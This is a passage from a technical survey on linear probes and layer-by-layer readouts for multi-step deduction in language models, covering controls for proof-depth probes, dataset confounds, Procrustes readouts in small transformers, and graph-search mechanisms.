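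A better test would measure ordering accuracy for each pair of adjacent proof depths. At each layer, it would count how often a statement at depth 1 gets a higher score than a statement at depth 0 from the same proof, and repeat this for each pair up to depths 4 and 5. Guessing would score 50%, and neither the offset nor the scale could affect the result. If later layers hold deeper inferences, accuracy on depths 0 and 1 should level off several layers before accuracy on depths 4 and 5. If all five curves rise together, the diagonal was an artefact.

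Each comparison should have its own probe, because a single set of weights has to be a compromise between them. The 6,026 test pairs are enough data for this. If they are evenly spread, there would be about 1,200 per comparison, and at 75% accuracy the standard error would be about 1.2 percentage points.

Calibrating the predictions would help less. If nearly every proof has one statement at each depth, a calibrated probe with no information would predict about 2.5 for every statement. Its errors would be smallest at depths 2 and 3, and the other depths would seem to become predictable later only because they are further from the average.

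Yes-or-no questions also avoid the problem. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on artificial maths problems and probed them for facts such as whether the answer depends on a particular quantity. For each layer, they plotted the probe's accuracy against the quantity's distance from the query. This method involves no offset, but each distance group needs both "yes" and "no" cases, because otherwise a probe biased towards "yes" could create a false pattern.

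For deduction, the corresponding question is whether the model has marked a statement as proven. Forward chaining predicts a more specific pattern here than a diagonal. Suppose that by some layer the model has marked Fiona as cold, green and young, but not yet as smart, red or nice. A probe could then use the marks to separate young from smart, but not red from nice, since neither is marked. Some layers later all six are marked, and the marks no longer separate any of them. Unless the model also records when it derived each statement, each pair of adjacent proof depths should be easy to order only over a limited stretch of layers, and that stretch should come later for deeper pairs. The mild decline after layer 25 might be the end of this process, but a single rank correlation per layer can't show whether the five stretches come one after another.

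## Controls: what else could let a probe predict proof depth

A probe at layer 25 could put every pair of neighbouring proof depths in the right order even if the model had not deduced the statements. The wording of the puzzle can contain cues that correlate with proof depth. The probe can also learn the labels itself, using the hidden states only to identify the words. Controls estimate how much of the probe's score each of these could explain.

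### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe does on labels that the model can't have learned anything about. They trained probes on hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. If "cat" drew the adverb tag, every "cat" in the data counted as an adverb. A probe can only get these tags right by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

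Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes tag words equally well, but the larger one could have reached almost the same score by memorising. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so linear probes can memorise too. Cutting the larger probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

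Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. On a grammar task, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer and relies on them more there. Comparing proof-depth probes across layers raises the same problem, since early layers are closer to the raw words.

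The direct equivalent for proof depth would give each statement a random number from 0 to 5, so that "Fiona is green" might count as 4 in every theory. A linear probe on Qwen3-14B's hidden states has 5,120 weights, one for each entry, and ProofWriter reuses a small set of names and traits, so the probe could probably memorise many of these numbers. The node-only baseline of Zhong and colleagues partly addresses this concern, because memorised wording would help that baseline too, and it scored poorly at every layer.

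A control for wording alone doesn't rule out a probe that combines the wording with information about the theory. A stricter control would pair each trait with another at random, such as red with young, and train the probe on "Fiona is red" to predict the proof depth of "Fiona is young". These labels depend on the whole theory, as the real ones do, but the model is unlikely to compute them at that position. If the probe predicted them nearly as well as the real ones, the probe would probably be doing part of the deduction itself.

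### Shuffled labels and untrained models

Shuffling the labels reveals little about how much a probe can memorise. Shuffled labels have no pattern, so nothing the probe learns in training carries over to new examples, and even a very large probe should score at chance. The collapse in scores that Zhong and colleagues report therefore shows that their scoring doesn't favour a probe when there is no pattern to learn. A control task can measure memorisation because its random labels stay attached to the wording, so a probe that memorises them in training also scores better on the test set.

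Another control runs the same probe on a model with random weights. If the score stays high, it came from the input and the architecture, not from anything the model learned. Hewitt and Liang did this with an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. The linear probe scored 96.3% on the untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, so the two probes seem to have reached similar scores by different means, and the small gap in accuracy doesn't show that training added almost nothing.

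In an untrained transformer, attention still mixes the words of the theory into every later token. A probe on such a model might pick up which words the theory contains and roughly how often each appears. For this reason, Hou and colleagues compared their attention probe with one on a randomly initialized LLaMA, but Zhong and colleagues' three baselines don't include an untrained model.

### A model that always answers yes

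*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, September 2026) tested a probe for verdicts against several further controls. The test used 30 proof structures of 8 to 16 steps, each written out in 20 topics. The model read the premises and a candidate conclusion and had to answer YES or NO. Of the conclusions, 600 were valid and 600 were corrupted by a single change, such as an added "not".

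Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. The table shows how well other sources of information separated valid from corrupted conclusions, measured by AUC. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen corrupted one, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Source | AUC |
|---|---|
| Separate text encoder | 0.64 |
| Word overlap between premises and conclusion | 0.76 |
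| The model's own output scores | 0.89 |
| Linear probe on the hidden states | 0.96 |

Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this for all 30. They also chose the layer using only the training structures. With an ordinary random split, the probe could learn what a structure's valid conclusion looks like from training examples of the same structure on other topics.

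Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, similarly kept all hidden states from written reasoning on the same question together, either in training or in the test, because states from the same chain of thought are strongly correlated. Their probe predicts whether copying a state into a run where the model must answer directly makes the answer correct. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUC was 0.84 on new questions from the same task, 0.71 on a different task of the same reasoning type, and 0.65 on a task of a different reasoning type. A probe's score can therefore depend as much on how different the test material is from the training material as on whether the two overlap.

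The separate text encoder, a general-purpose model that turns a text into a single vector, tests whether any decent representation of the text would have been enough to predict proof depth. It scored below plain word overlap, so it missed at least one cue that simple counting finds. A low encoder score is therefore weak evidence that a text contains no cues, and the obvious cues need separate tests.

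The most interesting figure is the 0.89. For each question, Villuri and colleagues subtracted the model's output score for NO from its score for YES. The difference was always positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always answered YES. But the difference was larger for valid conclusions. When they moved the threshold from zero to a value fitted on the other structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because they shifted the scores towards zero.

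Researchers often take a gap between a probe and a model's answers as a sign of hidden knowledge, meaning information that the model has computed but does not express. The gap looks large when the probe's 0.96 is compared with the model's 50% accuracy, but most of the information was already in the output scores, which anyone can read without access to the hidden states. The probe added only 0.08 for this model, and 0.01 for the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A claim of hidden knowledge should therefore compare the probe with the output scores rather than with the single word that the model writes.

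The output scores come from the last layer, so they can't show at which layer the model reached its answer. The probe's AUC was at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and levelled off at about 0.95 by layer 16. These figures combine proofs of 8 to 16 steps, so they don't show whether longer proofs took more layers.

### Plausible conclusions and a maze

A probe could also get a high AUC because corrupted conclusions sound odd. Villuri and colleagues tested this by removing the premises and retraining the probe, which gave an AUC of 0.82. Replacing the premises with those of a different problem gave 0.83, compared with 0.96 for the right premises. About two thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing could therefore come from the conclusion alone.

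The results depended heavily on the type of corruption. For negations, the conclusion alone gave 0.93. When two things in the sentence swapped roles, so that both versions used the same words, the conclusion alone gave 0.59 and the full problem gave 0.92. The role swaps are the study's best evidence that the model compares a conclusion with its premises.

They then built a task with no such cues. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the candidate answer gives its final position. Every wrong position is the correct one for another list of the same difficulty, so the candidate alone gave exactly 0.50. With two or three moves, the probe reached 0.70 and the output scores 0.59. With four to six moves, the probe reached only 0.58 and the output scores 0.54. Adding up moves isn't deduction, but the result shows that a probe may find little multi-step computation in a small model when the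 text contains no cues to the answer.

Proof-depth probes need the same two tests. Zhong and colleagues removed the theory but didn't replace it with another one. Substituting another theory about the same people and traits would keep the input's usual form and length, so only the relation between statement and theory would be wrong.

### Probes for the type of reasoning

Cues can also come from how researchers assemble their data. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (June 2026), Sahoo, Jain and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (roughly, applying rules, generalising from cases, and finding the best explanation). At layer 32, the probe classified 250 questions of each type with 100% accuracy.

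Each reasoning type came from its own dataset, so the data couldn't separate type from dataset, and a probe for the dataset also scored 100%. The abductive questions had two answer options and the others had four. The number of options wasn't the only clue, because the probe remained almost perfect on the two datasets with four options, which still differed in vocabulary and subject.

Sahoo and colleagues then removed from the hidden states everything a linear formula could predict from the dataset's name, the number of options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the same as the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that the probe had detected only the format.

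That conclusion is too strong. Every dataset has exactly one type of reasoning, so removing the dataset's average hidden state also removes the average for that type. A linear probe would drop to about chance even if the model reasoned in three different ways. The paper acknowledges that this step may remove a real signal, and suggests removing only the number of options and the response length instead. Another check, a classifier that sees only the number of options, looks wrong. The paper reports a score of 33.3%, but the classifier should score 67% by labelling every two-option question abductive and guessing between the other two types.

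The study shows that 100% accuracy was not evidence of separate kinds of reasoning, because the design couldn't distinguish differences in reasoning from differences between datasets. A proof-depth probe would have the same problem if its shallow and deep examples came from different sources, such as one-step problems from one generator and five-step problems from another. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by comparing statements from the same proof.

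### Cues that go with proof depth

Even within one proof, statements at different proof depths differ in ways unrelated to deduction. Most obviously, "Fiona is cold" appears in the theory word for word, while "Fiona is green" does not. A probe that detects only this difference ranks the stated fact correctly against each of the five conclusions and is at chance on the other 10 pairs, so it gets 10 of the 15 pairs right on average.

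A model probably needs only a few layers to match a repeated sentence. Statements of proof depth 0, which repeat the stated facts, would therefore become recognisable before the others whether the model was copying or deducing layer by layer. A study can avoid this problem by leaving out the stated facts and starting with a comparison of proof depths 1 and 2, or by rewording the facts when it probes them.

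Long proofs also need more rules, so theories with deep conclusions tend to be longer. A probe that compares statements from different theories could use theory length to predict proof depth. In random problems, long chains are exponentially rarer than short ones, so Vompa and Tammet selected 50,000 training problems for each combination of proof depth and answer. This balancing doesn't remove the correlation between proof depth and the number of rules. Comparing statements within one theory removes it, because they share the same rules.

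That still leaves cues about individual statements, such as how often a trait appears. The table counts this for the Fiona puzzle.

| Statement | Proof depth | Mentions of the trait in the theory | People stated to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona is cold | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Fiona is green | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Fiona is young | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Fiona is smart | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Fiona is red | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Fiona is nice | 5 | 3 | 0 |

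Ranking the statements from most to fewest mentions gives a rank correlation of 0.47 with proof depth, and ranking them by the number of people gives 0.56. With only six statements, correlations of this size often arise by chance, so one puzzle doesn't show that the cue works across ProofWriter. But a node-only baseline can't rule out that possibility, because removing the theory removes the counts along with the deduction. The study would have to compute the counts and test how well they alone predict proof depth.

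The same problem can affect probes for other targets. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions themselves, and used probes on the hidden states before the answer to predict whether the answer would be correct. A baseline using four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, beat every probe on new material.

### The reference proof and the model's route

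The labels come from a reference proof, but the model may reach the conclusion in another way. If it composes rules, Fiona's six statements could become available after 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 rounds, instead of the 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 of forward chaining. The two sequences have a rank correlation of 0.97, so a probe that perfectly recovered the order of rule composition would score almost perfectly against the forward-chaining labels.

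The two methods can be distinguished by which labels they tie, but not by overall rank correlation. One could train the same probe on each set of labels and compare the errors on the pairs that only composition labels the same (green and young, smart and red). Excluding ProofWriter questions that have several proofs of different lengths would remove another source of mismatch.

Another problem is that Zhong and colleagues give the model each conclusion as text, so a good probe score may only show that the model can check "Fiona is red" when given that sentence, perhaps by working backwards from red to cold.

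One could test whether the model had already derived the statement by probing the last token of the theory before the statement is added. The hidden states there can reflect every rule but not the statement. If a probe could decode from them that Fiona is red, the model had derived this before seeing the statement. If the probe succeeded only after the statement was added, the model was probably checking the statement once it was given.

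Zhong and colleagues also probe statements where the model mentions them in its own written reasoning, so nobody has to supply the statements. But shallow conclusions usually appear before deep ones in a written proof, so a probe could learn to predict depth from position in the text. Vompa and Tammet avoid both problems by probing the rules' conclusions where they appear in the problem itself, which is possible because their models use full attention.

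### What adjacency adds to proof depth

Correct proof depths alone would give a rebuilt graph an F1 of about 0.86. This figure also applies to the adjacency probe, which Zhong and colleagues treat as separate evidence that the model represents a graph. It comes from their counts of test pairs, grouped by the difference in proof depth between the two statements in each pair.

| Difference in proof depth | Pairs | Pairs joined by an arrow |
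|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,026 | 5,425 |
| 2 | 4,816 | 518 |
| 3 | 3,575 | 365 |
| 4 | 2,342 | 202 |
| 5 | 1,145 | 88 |

Take the rule "an arrow joins two statements if their true proof depths differ by one". It finds 5,425 arrows, adds 601 false ones and misses the 1,173 arrows that span more than one step. Precision, the share of predicted arrows that are real, is 5,425 / 6,026 = 0.900. Recall, the share of real arrows that the rule finds, is 5,425 / 6,598 = 0.822. Combining them gives

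F1 = 2 × 0.900 × 0.822 / (0.900 + 0.822) ≈ 0.86.

The list omits pairs at the same proof depth, but including them wouldn't change the result. Depth is the longest-path label, which always increases along an arrow, so no arrow can join two statements at the same depth. The rule correctly predicts no arrow for these pairs, and true negatives don't affect F1. For comparison, predicting an arrow for every listed pair would give an F1 of only 0.54.

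In the proof about Fiona, the rule finds five of the seven arrows and adds no false ones. It misses the arrows from green to smart and from green to nice. In the proof about Charlie, it draws a false arrow between "Charlie is kind" and "Charlie is big". These statements are labeled 1 and 2, but neither supports the other.

The 1,774 listed pairs that the rule gets wrong could show whether an adjacency probe detects more than proof depth. A probe that relied only on proof depth would get all of them wrong, while one that detected the actual links between statements should do well. The rule scores 0.86 using the true proof depths, which no probe recovers perfectly, so we should not expect the same score from a real probe's estimates of proof depth. The 0.86 shows how much of an adjacency probe's score proof depth could account for.

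### How powerful should a probe be?

Researchers disagree about how simple a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were the most selective for tagging, but larger probes were more accurate at finding grammatical links between words, even after tuning for selectivity.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controls but object to control tasks that assign each word a random tag. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on its sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best possible predictor for a control task therefore only memorises each word's tag, which makes the control an odd standard for a task that depends on context. Proof depth depends on context even more, since "Fiona is nice" can take five steps to prove in one theory and none in another.

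*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. The method replaces the usual probe with a prompt. It scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, so by selectivity it would count as the probe that learns the most on its own instead of reading from the hidden states. Other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the error to the assumption that hidden states can't contain random tags, so any success on them must come from the probe.

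In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov proposed measuring a probe's effort as well as its accuracy, by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If proof depths 0 to 5 are equally common, sending each label without using the hidden states takes about 2.6 bits. A good probe reduces this number, but needing many examples or complicated weights increases it. This penalises memorising without a separate control task.

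None of these proposals settled the matter. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that the problem also affects an alternative to probing that many people expected to avoid it. Researchers using this method look for the part of the hidden state that stores a variable, swap in the value from another input, and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. To find that part, they first fit a map, usually linear, that rearranges the hidden state.

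Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task if the map between the hidden states and the algorithm's variables can be any reversible function. One assumption is that the hidden states never lose information about the input. A complicated enough map can then recover the whole input, run the algorithm and set the hidden state to whatever produces the right output.

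This also happened in an experiment with sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". Non-linear maps matched language models with random weights to the proposed algorithm with 100% accuracy, although these models couldn't do the task. For a model with 410 million parameters, the most powerful map was almost perfect throughout training, while linear maps became more accurate as the model got better at the task.

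The non-linear map failed, however, when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. Accuracy on ordinary test data hadn't revealed this problem, which is a good reason to hold out names, traits and proof structures from a proof-depth probe's training data.

In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, linear maps worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third, but non-linear maps worked equally well across layers. The mild decline that Zhong and colleagues found after layer 25 could likewise mean that the model encodes proof depth in a different form in later layers rather than discarding it. A more powerful probe might recover this information, but researchers would then need to run the same probe on an untrained model to see how much the probe itself contributes.

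Starting with a linear probe seems sensible, because it only computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's values, which can hardly carry out several steps of deduction. If the linear probe fails, a non-linear one can follow, as long as it gets the same controls and scores much lower on the untrained model than on the trained one.

### The controls a proof-depth study needs

The table lists the main controls and the studies that include them. Hou and colleagues probed attention for questions of proof depth 0 and 1, and Villuri and colleagues probed for verdicts, so neither group tested a full range of proof depths.

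| Control | What it rules out | Included by |
|---|---|---|
| Same probe on an untrained model | Input and architecture alone | Hou and colleagues |
| Statement without its theory | Memorised wording, plausibility | Zhong and colleagues, Villuri and colleagues |
| Statement with another theory | Effects of having any theory in the input | Villuri and colleagues |
| Word overlap and mention counts | Surface links between statement and theory | Villuri and colleagues (overlap) |
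| Control task | Labels learned by the probe itself | No proof-depth probe described so far |
| Whole proof structures held out | Recognition of familiar structures | Villuri and colleagues |
| Stated facts left out or reworded | Copying | No proof-depth probe described so far |
| Labels from rule composition as well | A different route through the proof | No proof-depth probe described so far |
| Conclusions read without appending them | Checking on demand | Vompa and Tammet |

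Several of the missing controls would take little extra work. A control task, labels from rule composition and a test without stated facts need only new probes on hidden states that Zhong and colleagues have already extracted. An untrained model and mismatched theories need new forward passes but no new data.

Vompa and Tammet's readout uses directions that the model learned rather than a probe trained on proof depth, so there are no proof-depth labels to memorise. Their matched problems also weaken many of the text cues.

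## Layer-by-layer readouts in transformers trained from scratch

Researchers who train a small transformer only on randomly generated deduction problems know every rule in its training data and the proof depth of every statement. They can also change one thing, such as the number of premises per rule, and test again. Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what text Qwen3-14B trained on, so if a probe on that model places "Fiona is red" late in a proof, part of the signal could come from puzzles in its training data. Ye and colleagues give such contamination as a main reason for training their models from scratch, and they kept every solution template used in testing out of the training data.

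Transformers trained from scratch still learn shortcuts, as the behavioural tests showed, but these are easier to measure. Vompa and Tammet read their models layer by layer, without giving the models the intermediate conclusions as text. Their basic 8-layer model has about 2.2 million weights and hidden states of 256 numbers.

### Rotating a layer onto the last one

The logit lens fails if layer 3 and layer 8 store a verdict along different directions. Vompa and Tammet saw this kind of drift in the role labels they add to the input, such as "fact" or "premise". The hidden states became less similar to the label vectors from layer to layer, but a rotation back towards the input restored much of the similarity.

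To read verdicts, they rotate the other way. They take a sample of training problems, stack the tokens' hidden states at layer ℓ into a matrix H(ℓ), and do the same at the last layer, L. They then choose

R(ℓ) = the orthogonal matrix R that minimises ‖H(ℓ)R − H(L)‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An orthogonal matrix can rotate or mirror the hidden states, but it can't stretch them or change the angles between them. This fit is called Procrustes alignment, and it has an exact solution. If H(ℓ)ᵀH(L) has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, then R(ℓ) = UVᵀ.

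For a token with hidden state h at layer ℓ, the readout is

a = RMSNorm(hR(ℓ)) · w(provable)
b = RMSNorm(hR(ℓ)) · w(unprovable)
P(provable) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

RMSNorm is the model's own rescaling step, and the two vectors w are the output layer's weights for its two possible answers.

The fit doesn't use the solver's list of provable statements, so the readout is not a probe trained on labels. Each layer uses a single rotation for all tokens, and this rotation can't combine a fact with a rule. But the last layer's hidden states contain the model's verdicts, so the rotation gets some indirect information about the answers. Suppose layer 1 encodes the number of rules, and the model tends to answer "provable" when there are many. Rotating the rule-count direction towards the "provable" direction would then bring layer 1's hidden states closer to the last layer's. The readout could favour the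 right answer at layer 1, before any deduction. One check would be to run the readout on the matched problems that differ in only a rule or two, where cues like the rule count are nearly the same.

### When the verdict on the query settles

Vompa and Tammet followed the query's token through the 8-layer model for proof depths 0 to 6. When every rule had one premise, the probability of the correct answer settled at about layer ⌈log₂ δ⌉, where δ is the proof depth. When every rule had three premises, it did not settle until layer δ. These layers are 1 and 2 at proof depth 2, and 3 and 6 at proof depth 6.

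The thresholds match those in the earlier table of bare laws for rule composition and forward chaining, and Vompa and Tammet take them as support for those two methods.

The one-premise claim is based on the 25th percentile of the probability of the correct answer, which is the lower edge of the band around the median. Three quarters of the problems have at least that probability, and the rest may converge later. The caption for three-premise rules doesn't specify a quantile, and neither caption gives a cutoff for "converges", so the two thresholds may not be strictly comparable.

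The 25th percentile is a better choice than the median here. If half of the queries are unprovable, a model that defaulted to "unprovable" until it found a proof would look correct on that half from the start. The 25th percentile would then be the median for the provable queries, which are the ones that need a derivation.

However, the 25th percentile rises above one half whenever more than 75% of the answers are right, whatever the reason. The accuracy of separately trained shallow models shows how serious this problem is. These figures are percentages on rules-first problems for models also trained on written proofs.

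| Proof depth | One premise, 2 layers | One premise, 4 layers | Three premises, 2 layers | Three premises, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.5 | 96.6 | 68.4 | 89.0 |
| 3 | 84.8 | 95.4 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| 4 | 85.9 | 93.4 | 63.8 | 70.3 |
| 5 | 83.9 | 91.8 | 60.3 | 65.1 |
| 6 | 85.5 | 92.3 | 59.1 | 60.3 |

With one-premise rules, two layers reach about 85% at every proof depth. If the first two layers of the 8-layer model do something similar, its 25th percentile could pass one half by layer 2 at any proof depth. Early settling is therefore weak evidence for composition.

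The delay with three-premise rules is more convincing. With these rules, two layers never reach 70%, and four layers pass 75% only at proof depths 2 and 3. The 8-layer model scores 90% at proof depth 5 and 81% at depth 6, so the later layers seem to compute something the earlier ones can't. This doesn't mean that each layer completes exactly one round, because then four layers should have been enough for proof depth 4.

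Vompa and Tammet also read out the verdict after each pass of the model that applies a single layer eight times, using problems of proof depth 6. On rules-first problems, the verdict settled before the sixth pass, which they attribute to shortcuts. On truth-first problems, it settled at about the sixth pass or later, as expected if the model uses forward chaining.

So they explain early settling by shortcuts in one model and by rule composition in the other. Both explanations may be right, but the readout at the query can't distinguish between them. The truth-first result is also a little hard to explain by composition, which they had considered particularly plausible on those problems because the main chain of rules always leads from one level of symbols to the next.

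### Provability across the problem text

The query's token shows only the verdict. To look for intermediate conclusions, Vompa and Tammet applied the readout to every token of truth-first problems and compared the results with the solver's list of provable statements. They tested models with increasing numbers of layers on problems up to proof depth 6. The F1 score rose with layer count, so the provability of intermediate statements was easier to read throughout the text in deeper models.

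Forward chaining would leave traces like these. In the earlier chain from fact A to query E, the model would have to record that B holds before deriving C, and B's own token is a natural place to record it. Vompa and Tammet think the result fits poorly with pure rule composition because composing rules doesn't require that record.

That argument works best if the model composes only the rules it needs for the query, but it could just as well compose rules for every symbol in parallel. Two scans would then produce A→C, A→D and A→E. Because A is a known fact, these rules and the original A→B let the model mark every statement in the chain as provable.

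*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) found a parallel method of this kind in small transformers. The researchers trained a 6-layer model on directed graphs with up to 41 nodes to name the next node on a path to a goal, which is equivalent to finding the next step of a proof with one-premise rules. They perturbed individual attention weights to find which ones mattered for the answer, then changed parts of the input to find what information each of those weights depended on.

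A method called path merging can explain the model's answers to nearly all the problems examined. Each node's token stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer can join two such sets, so the reach can double with each layer. This method wasn't found in a model with random weights. If a model did the same with rules, the token for A would store everything provable from A, including intermediate conclusions.

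Other work also supports doubling on one-premise chains. Sanford and colleagues found that attention patterns in their trained models matched the partial solutions in their logarithmic construction, most clearly in the accurate models. Ma and Sojoudi prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) that a transformer with k layers (k ≥ 3) can search a graph while looking 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 9 steps with six layers and 33 with eight.

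A model that composes rules can use more layers than the minimum. Saparov and colleagues found that many merges didn't use the largest sets available at that layer. Their model had more layers than it needed, so training didn't favor finishing in as few as possible. A composing model with spare layers could settle well after layer log₂ δ and look more like one that uses forward chaining.

The timing of intermediate statements would be more informative than a single F1 score. One could record the first layer at which the readout marks each provable statement and compare that layer with the statement's proof depth. Vompa and Tammet instead break down their F1 results by the number of symbols in the problem.

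It's also unclear whether the models use the marks for direct answers, written proofs, or both. They were trained on the two tasks together, and both tasks draw on the same hidden states for the problem text. A written proof has to state the intermediate conclusions, so the models may mark them for that purpose even if the direct answers don't depend on the marks.

Vompa and Tammet conclude that a model need not learn a single algorithm, and that what it learns may lie between forward chaining and rule composition. A mixture is plausible because the same 8-layer model was trained on rules with one, two and three premises. It could compose the single-premise rules, which takes little computation, and apply the others only after deriving all their premises. The readouts are compatible with this, but a model that combined forward chaining with shortcuts would produce similar curves.

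### Distance from the question

Ye and colleagues had already found a relation between layers and distance in 2024, using school-style maths problems. Their generator defines quantities in terms of one another, for example by making one number the sum of two others, and shuffles the sentences. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small. They trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch on problems with up to 15 or 21 operations, along with solutions that contained only the necessary steps.

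A model can write such a solution only if it can determine which quantities the answer depends on. To test whether the model's hidden states encoded this before it started writing, Ye and colleagues cut the text off after the question, appended the name of one quantity, and probed the last token for whether that quantity was necessary. The probe was linear, but they also trained a small change to the input embeddings so that the frozen model could handle the unfamiliar format. They ran the same procedure on a randomly initialised model as a control. At the last layer of the trained model, the probe was right 99.6% of the time on problems with 21 operations and 95.5% of the time on problems with 32, which is well beyond the training range.

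They then probed each layer of a 20-layer model for quantities at distances 1 to 8 from the one in the question. Probes on early layers did well on nearby quantities, while probes on later layers were more accurate overall and also worked for distant ones. Models of other sizes showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that later layers can hold the results of longer chains of dependencies.

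However, the chains run backwards from the question, so this order differs from that of forward chaining. In the Fiona puzzle, "Fiona is nice" directly requires that she be green and red. A backward search would therefore mark "Fiona is red" as necessary in its first step and reach "Fiona is young" last, whereas forward chaining derives them in rounds 4 and 2 respectively. Late layers in this experiment hold statements that are far from the question, which may be close to the given facts.

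The layer-by-layer comparison includes only necessary quantities, for which "yes" is the correct answer. A growing bias towards "yes" in later layers could therefore produce the same pattern, because accuracy on the nearby quantities had little room to improve. Ye and colleagues also warn against equating t steps with t layers, since one layer may compute several steps, perhaps less accurately.

Another of their probing results fits parallel composition better than a search that starts from the question. The probe used hidden states from before the question appeared to predict whether one quantity depended on another, directly or through a chain. It was right about 99% of the time on both dependent and independent pairs, even for quantities that the later question didn't need. The model seems to work out much of the full table of dependencies in advance, and this table is similar to the sets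 of reachable nodes that Saparov and colleagues found.

Layer count also affected accuracy, even though these models write out their solutions. Averaged over all the tests, a 4-layer model with vectors of 1,920 numbers scored 68.6%, while a 20-layer model about half its size, with vectors of 576 numbers, scored 94.0%.

The deduction steps follow the order of the layers much more closely when the facts are stored in the model's weights. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* trained GPT-2 models on questions with up to four links, such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" The last token before the answer was the only position where linear probes could recover all the intermediate people. Replacing that token's hidden state with one from a question with a different first person along the chain had the largest effect at layer 1. Replacements that changed the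 second person had an effect mainly at layers 2 and 3, and those that changed later links did so at later layers.

Composing relations directly would require the model to store many more answers, which may be why it takes the links one at a time. With 20 relations there are 400 possible pairs, and each pair would need a table of answers for 100 starting people, or 40,000 entries in total. The paper also proves that a model needs at least k/(8pdH) layers for k links if the attention pattern doesn't depend on the starting person. Here p is the number of bits per number, d the vector length and H the number of attention heads. For the smallest GPT-2 with 32-bit numbers, the bound requires a second layer only beyond about 2.4 million links, so it can't explain the pattern at four links.

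### From labelled symbols to English

The role labels in Vompa and Tammet's models probably make the layer-by-layer results unusually clear. Each token's input is the vector for its symbol plus vectors for its roles, so the conclusion of a rule is already labeled "rule" and "conclusion" in the input. A model reading English has to work out these roles itself, which could delay every inference by several layers. With that delay, inferences might still appear in the same order across layers, but thresholds such as "layer 3 for proof depth 6" would change.

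Saparov and colleagues repeated their training with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" in place of graph edges, and the models learned in much the same way. In both formats, larger graphs made the task harder to learn. With symbolic graphs, adding parameters to the model didn't remove this difficulty, so a method found in a small model on small problems may not appear in a large model on large ones.

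Reading every token is harder to transfer to the Fiona puzzle. In the symbolic problems, each symbol stands for one complete statement, so "provable" has a clear meaning at its token. In the Fiona puzzle, which has four people and a rule that smart people are red, the word "red" in that rule could apply to any of them, and no token in the theory stands for "Fiona is red". A single probability of "provable" at that word would be ambiguous even if the model had derived the right conclusion for each person.

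In most pretrained language models, the hidden states at a rule near the start of the puzzle can't contain information about a fact that comes later, so the model has to store its conclusions at later tokens. The readout could therefore find few signs of deduction across the theory's tokens even if the model performed forward chaining perfectly.

Fitting the rotation would also take more data for Qwen3-14B, because the rotation has 32,640 free parameters for hidden states of 256 numbers and would have about 13 million for Qwen3-14B's 5,120. With too small a sample, the rotation could fit accidental features of the calibration problems, so the readout would need testing on new rules and proof structures, just as a trained probe would.

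## Pretrained models on longer chains and at larger sizes

The small transformers trained from scratch were trained on only one task. A pretrained model such as Llama or Qwen uses the same layers to predict every kind of text, so it may have no layers available for the sixth step of a proof. ProofWriter's questions stop at proof depth 5, so studies of longer chains in pretrained models use other tasks: family relations, people standing in a queue, and linked facts about the real world.

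### Family stories with 2 to 10 relations

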